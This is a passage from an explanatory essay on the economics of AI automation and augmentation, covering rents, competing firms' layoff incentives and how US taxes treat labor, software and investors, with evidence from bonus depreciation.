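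Acemoglu and colleagues argue that managers in conflict with a union may automate partly to weaken it. Even without a union, a firm that depends on its workers' specialized knowledge to make a very profitable product has a reason to make those workers more replaceable. They also note that a firm may accept lower overall productivity if its managers and shareholders still end up with more because their share has grown.

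The evidence on rents is consistent with a bargaining motive but does not establish it, because any firm that minimizes costs will automate expensive jobs first. To identify the motive, researchers would need to find firms that bought a machine even though a tool for their workers would have been more productive.

AI can also weaken workers' position without replacing them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Teleperformance, a call center company, used AI to analyze video from the homes of workers in Colombia. The system logged workers as idle if they did not use the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers screenshots of suspected violations. A firm that can enforce effort this way has less need to pay generously for it, so its profits can rise even if its workers produce no more.

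### New tasks and their inventors

Rents distort the creation of work as well as its automation. Suppose a new product creates a task worth $38 an hour, but employers would have to pay $40 for it. No employer will offer the job. The people who could do it earn only $30 an hour elsewhere, so society loses $8 for every hour nobody works at it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms hire too few people for high-rent tasks for this reason. An inventor who could create such tasks will therefore see too small a market for them.

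Inventors of new tasks may also collect only a small part of the value they create. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. American statistical agencies first recognized "data scientist" as an occupation in 2018, and by 2024 the country had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000. The companies whose products generated the data had no claim on those salaries. Employers also have reason to underpay for tools that teach new skills, because a trained worker can take those skills to a competitor. Automation tools are easier to sell because the customer already knows the wages they would save.

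But automation creates value for others too. Competitors copy it, customers get lower prices, and, as Hémous and colleagues found for machinery, companies near other automation inventors invent more automation themselves. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators capture only about 2 percent of the total value of their innovations. Investors may therefore put too little money into both automation and technology that creates new tasks. For them to favor automation too much, inventors of new tasks must capture an even smaller share of the value they create than inventors of automation do, which is plausible but hard to measure.

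### Path dependence

Inventors build on earlier inventions, so an early lead for one kind of technology can persist. Companies have little reason to consider how their choice of technology will affect the cost of other companies' later projects. If automation already has more data, more trained engineers and more proven products, the next automation project will be cheaper than the next new-task project, even if society would be better off with a few years of investment in new tasks.

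Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI companies that already sell automation to keep developing it, and say these companies may fear that tools for workers would reduce sales of their main products. Tools that need years of investment also have to compete with automation that is ready to sell. However, Hémous and colleagues did not find that individual machinery makers persist with automation in this way, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to correct itself eventually if tools for workers are a missed opportunity. Path dependence makes a bias toward one kind of technology last longer, but it doesn't prove that the bias is wrong, because a technology's history can also favor the better option.

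### Competing firms and their shared customers

In the example of the $40 worker, a single firm's decision causes the waste. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) describe waste that arises only when firms compete. Workers are also customers, so they spend less when a firm replaces them. That firm keeps all the savings on wages, but its competitors bear most of the fall in spending.

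In their model, each of N identical firms chooses what share of its jobs to automate. Let s be the saving per automated job, d the spending that the industry loses when a worker loses a job, and k a measure of how quickly jobs become harder to automate. Each firm bears only d/N of the lost spending, so it automates a share

(s − d/N)/k

of its jobs. To maximize their combined profit, the firms would automate only (s − d)/k.

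Suppose workers earn $40 an hour and AI does the same work for $20, so the saving, s, is $20. Displaced workers replace half their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income in this industry, so the industry's lost sales, d, are $40 × 0.5 × 0.5, or $10. In this example, k is $40.

| Number of firms | Lost spending that each firm bears | Share of jobs automated | Profit gained per job, compared with no automation |
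|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 25% | $1.25 |
| 2 | $5.00 | 37.5% | $0.94 |
| 10 | $1.00 | 47.5% | $0.24 |
| 100 | $0.10 | 49.8% | $0.02 |

With a hundred firms, competition eliminates nearly all the profit from automation, yet no firm gains by holding back. A firm that kept its workers would still lose sales when its competitors cut jobs. An agreement to automate less would fail because each firm would do better by breaking it. The model therefore fits poorly with the idea that automation is good for investors, because an investor in one firm wants that firm to automate, while an investor who owned every firm in the industry would want them all to slow down.

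Several assumptions may make the problem look larger than it is. Firms in the basic model sell the same quantity however much they automate, so weaker demand lowers only prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure incomes in dollars and do not count what customers gain when prices fall. In discussing AI that produces more than people do, they acknowledge that this understates the benefit to consumers.

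Firms' owners gain income when workers lose it, and they could spend it on other goods or lend it to people who would. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rich owners buy little more of what mass-market firms sell, and that these firms cannot quickly switch to luxury goods. If owners save the money, interest rates would normally fall until somebody borrowed and spent it, but rates cannot fall much once they are near zero.

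Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, mainly study how far interest rates can do this. They also find that automating firms ignore the demand they destroy, and that the economy can fall into a slump if the central bank does nothing. If the bank instead keeps the economy at full employment, automation leads to a boom. Firms invest first, and workers' consumption rises later because higher output more than makes up for their smaller share of it. The bank faces two difficulties. Early on, full employment requires lower real wages, and because employers rarely cut pay in dollar terms, this happens through inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero. Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump or calling it the most likely outcome.

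In *The Demand Externality of Automation*, Bayraktar (2026) studies the same trade-off between higher productivity and lower labor income in an economy where wages and returns adjust to clear markets. Bayraktar calls the paper deliberately "two-sided".

Layoffs attributed to AI are so far too few to test any of these models. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall while many firms replace workers at once. They describe their result as a structural vulnerability, not a diagnosis of a current crisis.

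### Three arguments for changing direction

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Steering Technological Progress* (2020) that society might prefer a different mix of technologies even if firms wasted nothing. Inventions change wages, but inventors ignore these changes when they choose what to work on. This would not matter if governments could redistribute income at no cost, because society could pursue the most productive invention and compensate the losers. But redistribution is costly and incomplete, so Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that society should sometimes accept a less productive invention that does more for low-paid workers.

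For example, one project might bring investors and customers $100 and cost low-paid workers $30, while another brings $75 and costs workers $10. If redistribution were free, the first would be better, with a net gain of $70 against $65. But if it costs $2 to deliver each $1 of compensation, the first leaves $40 after compensating the workers and the second leaves $55.

The conclusion also requires somebody to know in advance how an invention will affect wages. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest looking at whether it complements labor, how much the affected workers earn, and how much labor goes into the goods involved. Gans's doubts about predicting a tool's effect on jobs apply here. In later versions of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that if technology devalues labor enough, steering becomes less worthwhile and redistribution has to do more.

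Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) starts from the theory that inventors follow profit, and argues that profit can be a poor guide to social value when technologies differ in their side effects on others or in how far their sellers can raise prices above cost. Because inventors respond to differences in profit, a modest gap between profit and social value can lead to a large error in what they invent. Acemoglu combines estimates of how strongly innovation responds to profit with rough figures for the side effects and markups, and finds potentially large distortions in industrial automation, health care and energy, though he calls the evidence suggestive. The response of invention to profit is the best-documented part of the argument. The size of the side effects is much less certain, and for automation it depends largely on how one measures the harm to workers.

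In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI designed to imitate people tends to replace them, and that workers whom employers can easily replace lose economic and political bargaining power. In his view, the people who direct AI have excessive incentives to imitate. Researchers have treated human performance as the goal since Alan Turing proposed his imitation test in 1950, executives find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new one, and policymakers add to the incentives through taxes. He calls this a trap because workers who have lost their power cannot insist on a share of the gains or on a change of direction.

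Brynjolfsson also claims that augmentation creates more value in the long run. He asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of his time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine or air travel, because most of the rise in living standards since then came from new goods and services. This is a good argument for invention, but it makes investors' behavior harder to explain. If augmentation is worth more, investors should want to fund it, unless most of its value goes to other people or arrives too late for investors to benefit.

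### The case against a gap

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) and *The Turing Transformation* (2023), arguing that automating one person's task can augment someone else. When a machine takes over a scarce skill, people who lacked that skill can do the rest of the job, and their other abilities become more valuable. AI researchers who try to match human performance at a task may therefore raise many workers' incomes and reduce inequality. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recommend judging a technology by its results, whatever its designers intended.

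Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even the imaginary Automator, which would destroy the value of aircraft mechanics' training, could make pilots and crew more valuable because they would spend less time on the ground. It could also open aircraft maintenance to people who would otherwise have earned less, as ride-hailing did with driving. In the example of the $40 worker, if the $36 machine let somebody move from a $25 job to a $32 job, that $7 gain would turn society's $6 loss into a $1 gain. Whether such gains are usually large enough depends on the technology, and the estimates for 1980 to 2016 suggest they did not protect the groups most exposed to automation.

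Competition passes cost savings on to customers, which is another reason to doubt that investors gain at society's expense. In the same example, competing firms would cut their prices until customers received the $4, but society would still lose $6 because the worker still loses $10. If customers receive most of the savings, investors' return on automation may be modest, so large savings on wages don't necessarily make automation more profitable to fund.

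Acemoglu and colleagues consider the simplest reply, that tools for workers may be harder to build or less profitable. Workers may resist tools that require them to learn new skills, and companies that expect AI to exceed all human abilities within a few years have little reason to invest in tools for people. But Acemoglu and colleagues argue that tools for workers should often be easier to build, because an automated system has to be nearly flawless while an assistant only has to improve on what the worker could do alone. This advantage shrinks as AI systems become more reliable.

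Tools for workers can be unprofitable for two reasons. Customers may not want them, in which case investors are right to avoid them. Or the tools may be valuable but earn little because workers and competitors take most of the gain, in which case the private return is lower than the social return. The fact that investors fund few of these tools is not enough to tell which reason applies.

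## How taxes treat labor, software and investors

Taxes can also make automation worth more to its owner than to society, because governments tax wages and machines differently. Economists compare the two using effective tax rates, which measure the total tax on a wage or an investment return, after deductions and credits, as a share of its pre-tax value. In the United States, the rate is around 25 percent on labor and close to zero on software. This gap is a poor measure of how strongly taxes push a company to replace a worker.

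### The tax on a wage

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, measure the tax on labor as the difference between what an employer pays for a worker and what the worker receives. Suppose an employer spends $100 on a worker, with $90 going to salary and $10 to health insurance and pension contributions. Payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare, take 15.3 percent of the salary, or $13.77, counting both the employer's half and the worker's. Income tax averages about 10 percent for people below the 95th percentile of income, or $9. Neither tax applies to the benefits, but studies suggest that workers value a dollar of benefits at only about 65 cents, so Acemoglu and colleagues count the remaining $3.50 as a tax. The total is $26.27. Using national data on pay and benefits, they estimate the tax on labor at 25.5 percent.

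Part of this is arguably not a tax. The government never receives the $3.50, and the law professor Daniel Hemel points out in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* that Social Security contributions raise the worker's own pension later. If half of her contribution comes back as pension, the rate on labor falls to about 20 percent.

Other adjustments raise it. A person who takes a job may lose welfare or disability payments, which works like an extra tax on working. Governments spend about $4,900 a year more on someone who is out of work, roughly 8 percent of average compensation, and adding this gives a rate of 33.5 percent. (The "above 28.5 percent" that some accounts quote comes from Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of the conference draft, and does not appear in the published paper.)

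### The tax on software

The tax on software is harder to work out because the company pays for the software once and deducts the cost over time. Suppose a company spends $100 on software that loses a quarter of its value each year, and its investors want a return of 5 percent. Without taxes, the software would have to earn $30 a year, with $25 to cover the lost value and $5 for the investors.

With a corporate tax, the earnings needed per dollar of software are

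(i + δ) × (1 − T × z) / (1 − T)

where i is the return that investors require, δ (delta) is the share of the software's value lost each year, T is the corporate tax rate, and z is the value today of all the deductions the company will take on each dollar it spends. If the company can deduct the whole cost immediately, z is 1. If it has to wait, z is lower, because a deduction next year is worth less than one now. The table uses the current corporate rate of 21 percent.

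| How the company deducts and pays for $100 of software | Cost after deductions | Earnings needed per year | Left after wear | Investors receive | Tax rate at company level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts as the software wears out, shareholders' money | $82.50 | $31.33 | $6.33 | $5 | 21% |
| Deducts at once, shareholders' money | $79.00 | $30.00 | $5.00 | $5 | 0% |
| Deducts at once, borrowed money | $79.00 | $28.95 | $3.95 | $5 | −27% |

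When a company deducts the whole cost of software in the year of purchase, which tax lawyers call immediate expensing, its rate falls to zero. The government in effect pays 21 percent of the price and later takes 21 percent of the earnings, so the company earns the same return on its own share of the cost as it would without a tax. In the last row, the company also deducts its interest. Each $5 of interest saves $1.05 in tax, so software that earns only $3.95 can cover a $5 interest bill.

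The owners then pay their own taxes on what they receive, although many owe nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that households held only 37 percent of corporate shares directly in 2018, down from 58 percent in 1981, and they assume that the funds and retirement accounts holding the rest pay no further tax. According to *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the tax rate on a corporation's software, including the owners' taxes, is 7.8 percent when shareholders provide the money and −23.3 percent, a subsidy, when lenders do. The subsidy is this large partly because a company can deduct all of its interest, including the part that only compensates the lender for inflation, while most lenders pay little or no tax on that interest. With the typical corporate mix of about one-third debt,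 the rate is 1.8 percent.

### How the gap grew

Acemoglu and colleagues make the same calculation for each year since the 1980s, covering corporations and businesses whose owners pay the tax personally. They find that the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts, while the rate on labor hardly changed. About half of the fall came from faster deductions. Congress let companies immediately deduct 30 percent of the cost of new equipment in 2002, 50 percent in most years from 2008 and all of it from 2018. Most of the rest of the fall came from lower taxes on corporate profits.

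Whether the tax bias of the 2010s looks new depends on the starting year of the comparison. In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick suggests that the tax credits and fast write-offs of 1981 to 1986 were more generous to equipment than the recent rules. If he is right, the 2010s look more like a return to an old bias.

### A worker against a machine

At these rates, a company must pay about $134 ($100 ÷ 0.745) for a worker to keep $100 after tax, but about $105 ($100 ÷ 0.95) for the person who supplies a machine to keep the same amount. The company would therefore choose the machine even if it used up to 27 percent more real resources than the worker.

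This calculation needs a correction because the two rates apply to different amounts. The 25.5 percent rate applies to everything the worker earns, while the 5 percent rate applies only to the machine's net return, after the company has covered the wear. For the $100 of software, the net return is $5 out of a yearly cost of $30, so a 5 percent tax rate adds about 26 cents, or less than 1 percent of that cost. The machine that costs $100 without taxes therefore costs $101 with them, and it could use about 33 percent more resources than the worker and still be cheaper.

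The correction widens the gap but also changes its source. If the rate on software were still 20 percent, as it was in 2000, the machine would cost $104 and its advantage would be 29 percent. By this measure, the tax cuts of the past two decades added only about four percentage points, and nearly all of the advantage comes from taxes on wages, which were already high. Payroll taxes also raise far more money than the corporate tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites an official estimate of $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from the corporate tax.

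The comparison also makes a strong assumption about the worker. Society gives up only $100 by employing her if she would otherwise stay at home and values her time at $100. If a machine replaces her and she moves to an equally productive job, she will produce $134 of output there and pay the same taxes. Her labor is then worth $134, which is what her employer was already paying, so the tax does not distort the employer's choice. The tax makes automation wasteful mainly to the extent that displaced workers end up working less.

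### The law after 2025

American taxes on AI development rose from their late-2010s levels during the first years of the generative AI boom. Under the 2017 tax law, the share of equipment and software costs that companies could deduct immediately fell to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and was due to reach zero in 2027. From 2022, companies also had to spread deductions for research costs, including the cost of developing their own software, over five years.

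Congress reversed this in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. The act made permanent the rule that lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of equipment and software, for property acquired after January 19, 2025 (EY, 2025). It also restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, but companies must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years (GBQ, *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act*). At a 5 percent discount rate, deducting $100 of foreign research saves a company about $14.50 in today's money, compared with $21 for domestic research.

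The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) compares corporate rates under the 2025 rules before and after the act. The first two columns assume the usual mix of debt and equity.

| Investment | Before the act | After the act | After, all equity | After, all debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Software made to order or in-house | 13.3% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
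| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% | −30.3% | −146.4% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

At a rate of −47.2 percent, investors end up with $1.47 for every dollar that a barely worthwhile research project earns. Most of this subsidy comes from a research tax credit, which companies receive on top of the deduction. The servers in a data center count as equipment. The building around them is probably taxed at a rate closer to the one in the last row, because the new rule for buildings covers only manufacturing and similar production.

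These changes lower the cost of using software much less than they lower the tax rates on it. The Congressional Research Service calculates that cutting the rate on ready-made software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent lowers a corporation's yearly cost of using it by only 1.7 percent, because software loses value so quickly that replacement makes up most of the cost. It expects the expensing rules to raise total business investment by about 1.3 percent. In the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, the economist Thomas Brosy estimates that a similar set of changes would raise investment by 1.5 percent by 2035.

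Brosy also gives some of the few international comparisons. Most rich countries limit interest deductions by much the same formula the United States now uses, but few let companies deduct the full cost of buildings immediately. They don't show to what extent other countries tax software more lightly than labor.

### Debt, equity and AI companies

The limit on interest deductions matters more for AI than for most industries. Companies can deduct interest only up to 30 percent of their earnings. From 2022 to 2024, the law measured earnings after subtracting depreciation (the deductions for equipment). The 2025 act went back to measuring earnings before depreciation. For example, a data center owner might earn $10 billion before depreciation, claim $8 billion of depreciation and pay $2 billion of interest. Under the 2022–2024 rule, its earnings would be $2 billion, so it could deduct only $0.6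 billion of interest that year. Under the current rule, the limit would be $3 billion, so it could deduct all $2 billion.

The change is small for the average corporation. The Congressional Research Service assumes that companies now deduct about 98 percent of their interest, up from 96 percent. A data center owner has far more depreciation than the average corporation, and immediate expensing increases it further while the company is building. EY notes that other interest rules became stricter in 2026, which may offset some of the benefit. Economists disagree about how much the law still favors debt. The Congressional Research Service finds a difference of 31 percentage points for software, while Brosy describes the advantage of debt as small.

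Start-ups get little from these deductions. They raise most of their money by selling shares, so they have little interest to deduct. Most also make losses, so they must carry their deductions forward until they have taxable profits. The lowest tax rates therefore go to profitable firms that borrow to build, such as the large technology companies. Their data centers can run software that replaces workers or software that assists them.

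### Capital gains and venture investors

A venture capital investor earns almost all her money by selling shares for more than they cost, so capital gains rules matter more to her than depreciation rules. The top federal rate on gains from shares held for more than a year is 23.8 percent, compared with 40.8 percent on interest. She also owes no tax on her gains until she sells.

Suppose an investor puts $100 into a start-up and its value grows by 10 percent a year for ten years, about the life of a venture fund. She sells for $259, pays $38 in tax and keeps $221, the same as earning 8.3 percent a year tax-free. If she had earned 10 percent interest instead and paid 40.8 percent tax on it every year, she would have $178, the same as earning 5.9 percent a year tax-free. Her effective tax rate is 17 percent on the start-up and 41 percent on the interest.

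Many owners pay less. The pension funds and university endowments that supply much of the money in venture funds generally pay no tax on their gains. Section 1202 of the tax code can exempt founders and early investors from federal tax on $15 million or more of gains from a small company's shares if they hold them for five years. Hemel describes how a founder can avoid the personal tax altogether. Amazon issued Jeff Bezos shares when they were almost worthless, and he does not have to sell them. He can borrow against them to pay for his spending, and when he dies, his heirs can sell them without paying tax on the growth during his lifetime. Hemel argues that much of this wealth is pay for work but is taxed at the rates for capital.

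These rules probably draw more money into start-ups and lead more talented people to found them. They don't favor automation directly, since a start-up that sells an assistant for mechanics gets the same treatment as one that sells a replacement for them. The section 1202 exemption may slightly favor augmentation. It excludes companies that perform services in fields such as law, health care and accounting, so a start-up that uses AI to sell finished legal work may not qualify, while one that sells software to lawyers would.

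### AI bought as a service

Most companies pay a monthly fee or a price per use for AI instead of buying a system. They deduct the fee when they pay it, as they do wages, so depreciation rules do not affect these customers.

For the customer, the remaining tax difference is the employer's half of the payroll tax. An employee with a salary of $100,000 costs her employer $107,650 before benefits, so an AI service that does the same work for $107,000 is slightly cheaper, even though it costs $7,000 more than her salary. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) considers this the only significant difference left in a company's choice between capital and labor. He still considers it minor, because he thinks workers bear the tax through lower pay.

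The wider tax gap depends on what the supplier does with the fee. Suppose an AI company spends $30 of every $100 it receives on staff and $60 on computing, and keeps $10 as profit. At 25.5 percent, taxes on staff come to $7.65, and corporate tax on the profit is $2.10. If the tax on computing is close to zero, about $10 of the $100 goes to the government, compared with $25.50 of every $100 the customer spends on a worker. The true figure for AI would be higher, because the chipmakers and power companies that supply the computing also employ people.

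Under expensing, a company can deduct the price of the imaginary AMT Assistant, a tool for its aircraft mechanics, just as it would the price of the Automator, which replaces them. Any technology that reduces the hours needed for a repair also reduces the taxes on those hours, so a tool that halves a mechanic's time on each job gets half the tax advantage of one that eliminates it. Taxes on labor most disadvantage technology that is profitable only when companies hire more people, such as technology that creates new tasks.

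Training is a clearer case of unequal treatment. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, traces the problem to a 1933 Supreme Court decision that compared learning to a capital asset that a business could not simply deduct. Congress has since allowed immediate deductions for machines but kept restrictions on education and training. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors lower taxes on investment, Muresianu also wants Congress to raise the cap on what companies can deduct for training. The Congressional Research Service, however, treats training specific to one firm as fully deductible, so the cap matters mainly for products like AMT Liftoff, which teach skills that workers can take to another employer.

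### Is immediate expensing a subsidy?

Muresianu argues that the tax code does not favor automation. Companies have always been able to deduct wages in full, and he says that the 2025 act only gave short-lived assets the same treatment, while most buildings still get less favorable treatment. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, made the same argument for the Tax Foundation in reply to the 2020 paper. The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP, 2026) disagrees, pointing out that a company can deduct a $500,000 machine immediately but can deduct $500,000 of wages paid over ten years only as it pays them.

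Hemel answered an earlier version of ITEP's example. Money paid later costs less than money paid now, so a fair comparison needs a cheaper machine. With interest at 5 percent, ten yearly payments of $50,000 are worth about $386,000 today. A machine at that price costs about $305,000 after the company deducts it at a 21 percent tax rate. If the company instead puts $386,000 into another investment it can deduct at once, and pays the worker from it, the cost after tax is also about $305,000.

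Hemel's result depends on what the company does with the money while it waits to pay the wages. If it keeps the money in a bank account and pays 21 percent tax on the interest, it needs about $321,000 to cover the same after-tax wages, and the machine is 5 percent cheaper. The same applies to a company that borrows, because the interest deduction lowers the cost of paying early. Hemel accepts that taxes would favor robots if robots had a tax advantage over other investments. After the 2025 act, software has that advantage over offices, land and inventories, but not equipment or research. Neither Hemel nor ITEP is entirely right, but Hemel is closer, because a 5 percent difference is far smaller than ITEP's example implies.

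Michel claims that the 5 percent rate on software comes largely from ignoring the fact that expensing only postpones tax. Zwick raised a related concern about the 2020 paper, which uses data on the taxes corporations pay each year. The criticism may apply to the paper's data, but it does not show that taxes on software are high, because the Congressional Research Service, whose model accounts for the timing of every deduction, gets an even lower rate. Zwick's other argument, that a change in timing is worth little when interest rates are low, is stronger and agrees with the small effect on the cost of using software.

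Watson and Michel also distinguish ordinary returns from exceptional ones. Under expensing, an investment that barely pays for itself bears almost no tax, but a very profitable one is taxed. If software costs $100 and brings in $150 in today's money, the government contributes $21 to the cost and collects $31.50 from the earnings, for a net tax of $10.50, or 21 percent of the $50 profit. A shareholder at the top rate then pays up to 23.8 percent of what is left, so the combined rate can reach about 40 percent, close to the top rate on wages. Venture investors seek exceptional returns, so those who pay tax do not invest tax-free. The near-zero rate matters for borderline projects, where it can lead a company to buy so-so automation it would otherwise have rejected.

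### Does the tax code favor robots?

Hemel's broader objection is that "favor" means nothing without a baseline. Suppose someone earns $100, faces a 40 percent tax rate, and saves what is left after tax for a year at 10 percent interest. Under a full income tax, which also taxes the interest at 40 percent, she ends up with $63.60. If the interest is taxed at only 20 percent, she has $64.80. Under a consumption tax, which taxes only spending, she would have $66 to spend after tax. The system with the 20 percent rate, which resembles American law, favors savers compared with a full income tax and penalizes them compared with a consumption tax. Economists have argued for decades about which of those two taxes is the right ideal.

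This argument is a good reply to the objection that a lower tax rate on capital is unfair in itself. It is less relevant to automation, because Hemel and Acemoglu's team make different comparisons. Hemel compares what a company pays for a robot with what it pays for a worker, and finds that a consumption tax doesn't change which is cheaper. Acemoglu's team compares what the company pays for a worker with what the worker receives, and those amounts also differ under a consumption tax.

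Hemel also argues that a robot is partly labor. When a bar replaces its bartenders with machines, most of the price goes to the engineers who designed the machines, so one group of workers replaces another, and the engineers usually face higher tax rates than bartenders. This argument applies well to a software company whose main cost is its staff, but less well to today's AI developers, who also spend heavily on chips and data centers. The cost of the engineers' labor is also spread across millions of customers, so the tax on the engineers adds little to the price of each task.

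### Who bears the tax

The dispute depends on how people respond to taxes. Hemel cites what he calls the standard view among economists, that employees bear the entire burden of payroll taxes. On that view, a worker who costs $107,650 and earns $100,000 would earn $107,650 without the employer's payroll tax, so the tax gives her employer no reason to replace her. The view is plausible if people work about the same amount regardless of their take-home pay. It fails for workers on the minimum wage, whose pay cannot fall, and probably for some whose employers pay more than the market rate. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in take-home pay leads people to work about 0.7 percent more, so employers bear part of the tax in their model.

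The critics object more strongly to the paper's assumption that the supply of capital rises by 0.65 percent when the share of the return that savers keep rises by 1 percent. Zwick notes that an earlier study found figures from 6 to 14, and the economist Lawrence Katz thinks capital moves between countries too easily for the paper's figure to be safe. Robert Hall, who also took part in the discussion, called any value below 1 extremely low because wealthy people supply most of the capital. If the critics are right, taxing machines more, as the paper recommends, would drive investment away and hurt workers. Acemoglu replied that the best studies find a figure of about 0.7, though he called the evidence noisy.

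Some participants doubted that low taxes on machines are a mistake. James Poterba suggested that they might make up for other problems, such as the difficulty of patenting software, or reward companies whose new equipment spreads useful technology. Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the paper had little direct evidence. He expected differences in tax rates between countries, industries and kinds of investment to show up in the technology that companies choose.

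## Whether tax breaks for equipment have replaced workers

A low tax on equipment eliminates jobs only if companies respond by buying machines instead of employing people. Cheaper equipment has two opposing effects on employment. Companies use more equipment and fewer workers for each unit they produce, which economists call the substitution effect. Their costs also fall, so they can cut prices, sell more and hire more people, which is the scale effect.

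If companies pass their savings on to customers, employment changes by approximately

s × p × (η − σ) percent

where s is equipment's share of total costs, p is the percentage by which equipment becomes cheaper, and η (eta) is the percentage by which sales rise when prices fall by 1 percent. Here σ measures how easily companies can replace workers with equipment. Suppose equipment makes up 20 percent of costs and a tax break makes it 5 percent cheaper, so total costs fall by 1 percent. If η is 2 and σ is 0.5, employment rises by 1.5 percent. If σ is 3, employment falls by 1 percent. A negative σ means that equipment and workers are complements, so companies want more workers per unit of output when equipment gets cheaper.

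### Bonus depreciation in American factories

Much of the American evidence comes from bonus depreciation, the first-year deduction for equipment that Congress introduced in 2002. The rule is worth most for equipment that companies would otherwise deduct slowly. At 7 percent interest, a $100 deduction taken a year from now is worth $93 today, while one taken ten years from now is worth $51. Economists can therefore compare industries that buy slowly deducted equipment with industries that don't.

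Tax breaks clearly increased investment in equipment. Eric Zwick and James Mahon studied more than 120,000 companies and found that, relative to investment in ineligible assets, investment in eligible equipment rose 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010, according to the Tax Foundation's *Expensing Leads to More Investment and Higher Employment*.

Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, studied how the rule affected workers, using confidential census data on American factories from 1997 to 2011. They compared the third of factories that stood to gain most from the rule with the rest. The first group invested 15.8 percent more after the rule took effect, and by 2011 it employed 9.5 percent more people than if it had followed the same trend as the other factories. Employment of production workers rose by 11.5 percent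 and that of other staff by 8.1 percent.

Curtis and colleagues estimate that the scale effect alone raised the use of every input by about 10 percent. Production jobs grew by more than that, so they conclude that equipment and production workers are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of −0.44. Other jobs grew by less, which implies mild substitution, with a σ of 0.73. Investment also rose more in factories with cheaper labor, such as those in states with laws that weaken unions. If companies had used the tax break mainly to replace expensive workers, unionized factories should have responded most.

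The extra jobs did not come with higher pay. Average earnings fell by 2.7 percent in the factories that gained most from the tax breaks, because they hired more workers from groups such as the young and the less educated. After adjusting for who was hired, Curtis and colleagues can rule out a rise in average earnings of more than 1.7 percent. They also found no increase in productivity.

The scale effect is puzzlingly large. Bonus depreciation lowered the after-tax cost of new equipment by only about 2.25 percent on average. If equipment makes up a fifth of a factory's costs, total costs fell by about 0.45 percent. For scale to increase by 10 percent, sales would have to rise by 22 percent for every 1 percent cut in price, and hardly any product's sales respond that strongly. Bonus depreciation probably also helped by giving companies cash sooner, since Zwick and Mahon found the strongest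 response among small firms and those that saved tax immediately. Curtis and colleagues allowed for this in an extended model and got similar values for σ.

### Jobs in the surrounding counties

A factory can grow by taking customers from its competitors, so its hiring may overstate the jobs a tax break creates. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, looked at whole counties and at all industries instead of only manufacturing. They compared counties by the share of employees in industries with long-lived equipment, which was 56 percent in Atlantic County, New Jersey, and 16 percent in Hunterdon County. After 2002, the tax break raised employment by an average of 2.1 percent more in a county three-quarters of the way up this ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. Earnings per worker fell by about 0.5 percent in the same comparison, although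 shorter hours or a change in who had jobs could explain this.

Job gains in the most affected counties stopped after 2005, even though companies' investment responded more strongly when Congress revived the rule in 2008. Industries whose jobs were easiest to automate grew fastest at first and then declined fastest after 2006. Garrett and colleagues suggest that companies initially thought the tax break was temporary and used it to replace old equipment. Once they expected it to last, they may have reorganized production to need fewer people. If so, the permanent rule that Congress passed in 2025 could be worse for workers than the early results suggest. But the later years also included a deep recession, which makes this explanation hard to test.

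Garrett and colleagues calculate that the rule created 6.24 million jobs at a cost of $20,000 to $50,000 each. This is their weakest estimate because it assumes that no county gained jobs by drawing them from another. They acknowledge that comparing counties cannot show whether national employment rose or fell.

### Computers and routine jobs

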